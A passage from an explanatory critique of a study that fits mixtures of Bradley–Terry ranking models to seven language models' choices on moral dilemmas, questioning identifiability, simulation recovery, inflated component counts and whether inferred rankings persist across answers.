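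All of this is mathematically possible, and the warning about pooled rankings is sound. The specific cases are less certain, because the researchers selected the pairs of models they show, and DeepSeek and GPT-OSS have at least 20 pairs of components between them. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 50 items has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the highest of 20 such correlations would typically be close to 0.3. A shared component is meaningful only if its correlation is well above 0.3 or if the component reappears in a separate set of answers.

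### How many rankings the answers can support

Researchers can interpret the components only if the pooled proportions determine them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that they almost always do for two Bradley–Terry scales and at least five items. The exceptions, where infinitely many mixtures give the same proportions, have probability zero if the scales are chosen at random. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the field, describes this result as closing a long-standing gap and adds that many other cases remain open. The model of Chawla and colleagues allows five scales, each with its own rate of coin flips. It has about 250 free parameters and 1,225 proportions to estimate them from. That may well be enough, but having more proportions than parameters doesn't prove that the proportions determine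 the components.

The researchers simulated answers from known mixtures to check whether the fit recovered them, but did not prove that it would. With one scale, the recovered scores correlated at 1.00 with the true ones. With five, the correlation was 0.95, the errors were largest for the components with the least weight, and the fit consistently underestimated the rate of coin flips. Recovery was poor when many scales closely resembled one another and when most choices were random. The paper describes recovery as faithful for up to four components, but the simulations it lists used one, two, three and five.

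Four results in the table, including DeepSeek's 4.89 on the Moral Machine, have an effective number above 4. That requires all five components, and recovery is weakest with five. These results are also close to five, the maximum that the fit allowed. A fit that allowed ten scales might have produced seven for DeepSeek, or it might have shown that five was too many.

The simulations also assume that the answers come from a mixture of Bradley–Terry scales. If they don't, the fitted mixture can include extra components that compensate for the misfit. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) studies this problem and cites earlier observations that the fitted number is then generally too high. In simulations, Chaumeny (*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, 2022) found that Dirichlet process mixtures overestimate the number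 of groups slightly even when their assumptions hold, and sometimes considerably when they don't, although the results were often still interpretable. The effective number gives little weight to tiny components, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

A model with one scale and some hard comparisons could therefore look like a model with several rankings. The paper's narrow intervals, such as 4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek's 4.89, don't rule this out because they cover only the uncertainty that remains if the mixture model is correct.

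### One choice at a time

This mixture model draws a scale again for every choice, so a "ranking" in it need not last for more than one answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that in data of this kind, even two comparisons may come from different components, and that many earlier methods needed several answers known to come from the same component.

Each question to the seven models produced one choice, with no link to any other. DeepSeek may protect children in one answer and executives in the next, but the data don't establish whether protecting children goes together with protecting pregnant women. The link between those choices in the fitted rankings comes from the proportions. Drawing each choice independently from the same proportions, with no ranking behind it, would give the same data and therefore the same components.

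If a model keeps one ranking for a whole conversation, two people who ask for advice on several related dilemmas could each get consistent advice based on different values. If it draws a new ranking for every answer, both would get a mixture, and the advice could contradict itself within a single conversation. A researcher could test which happens by recording which answers occur together within single conversations, and varying the order of the dilemmas to check whether the same rankings appear regardless of which dilemma comes first.
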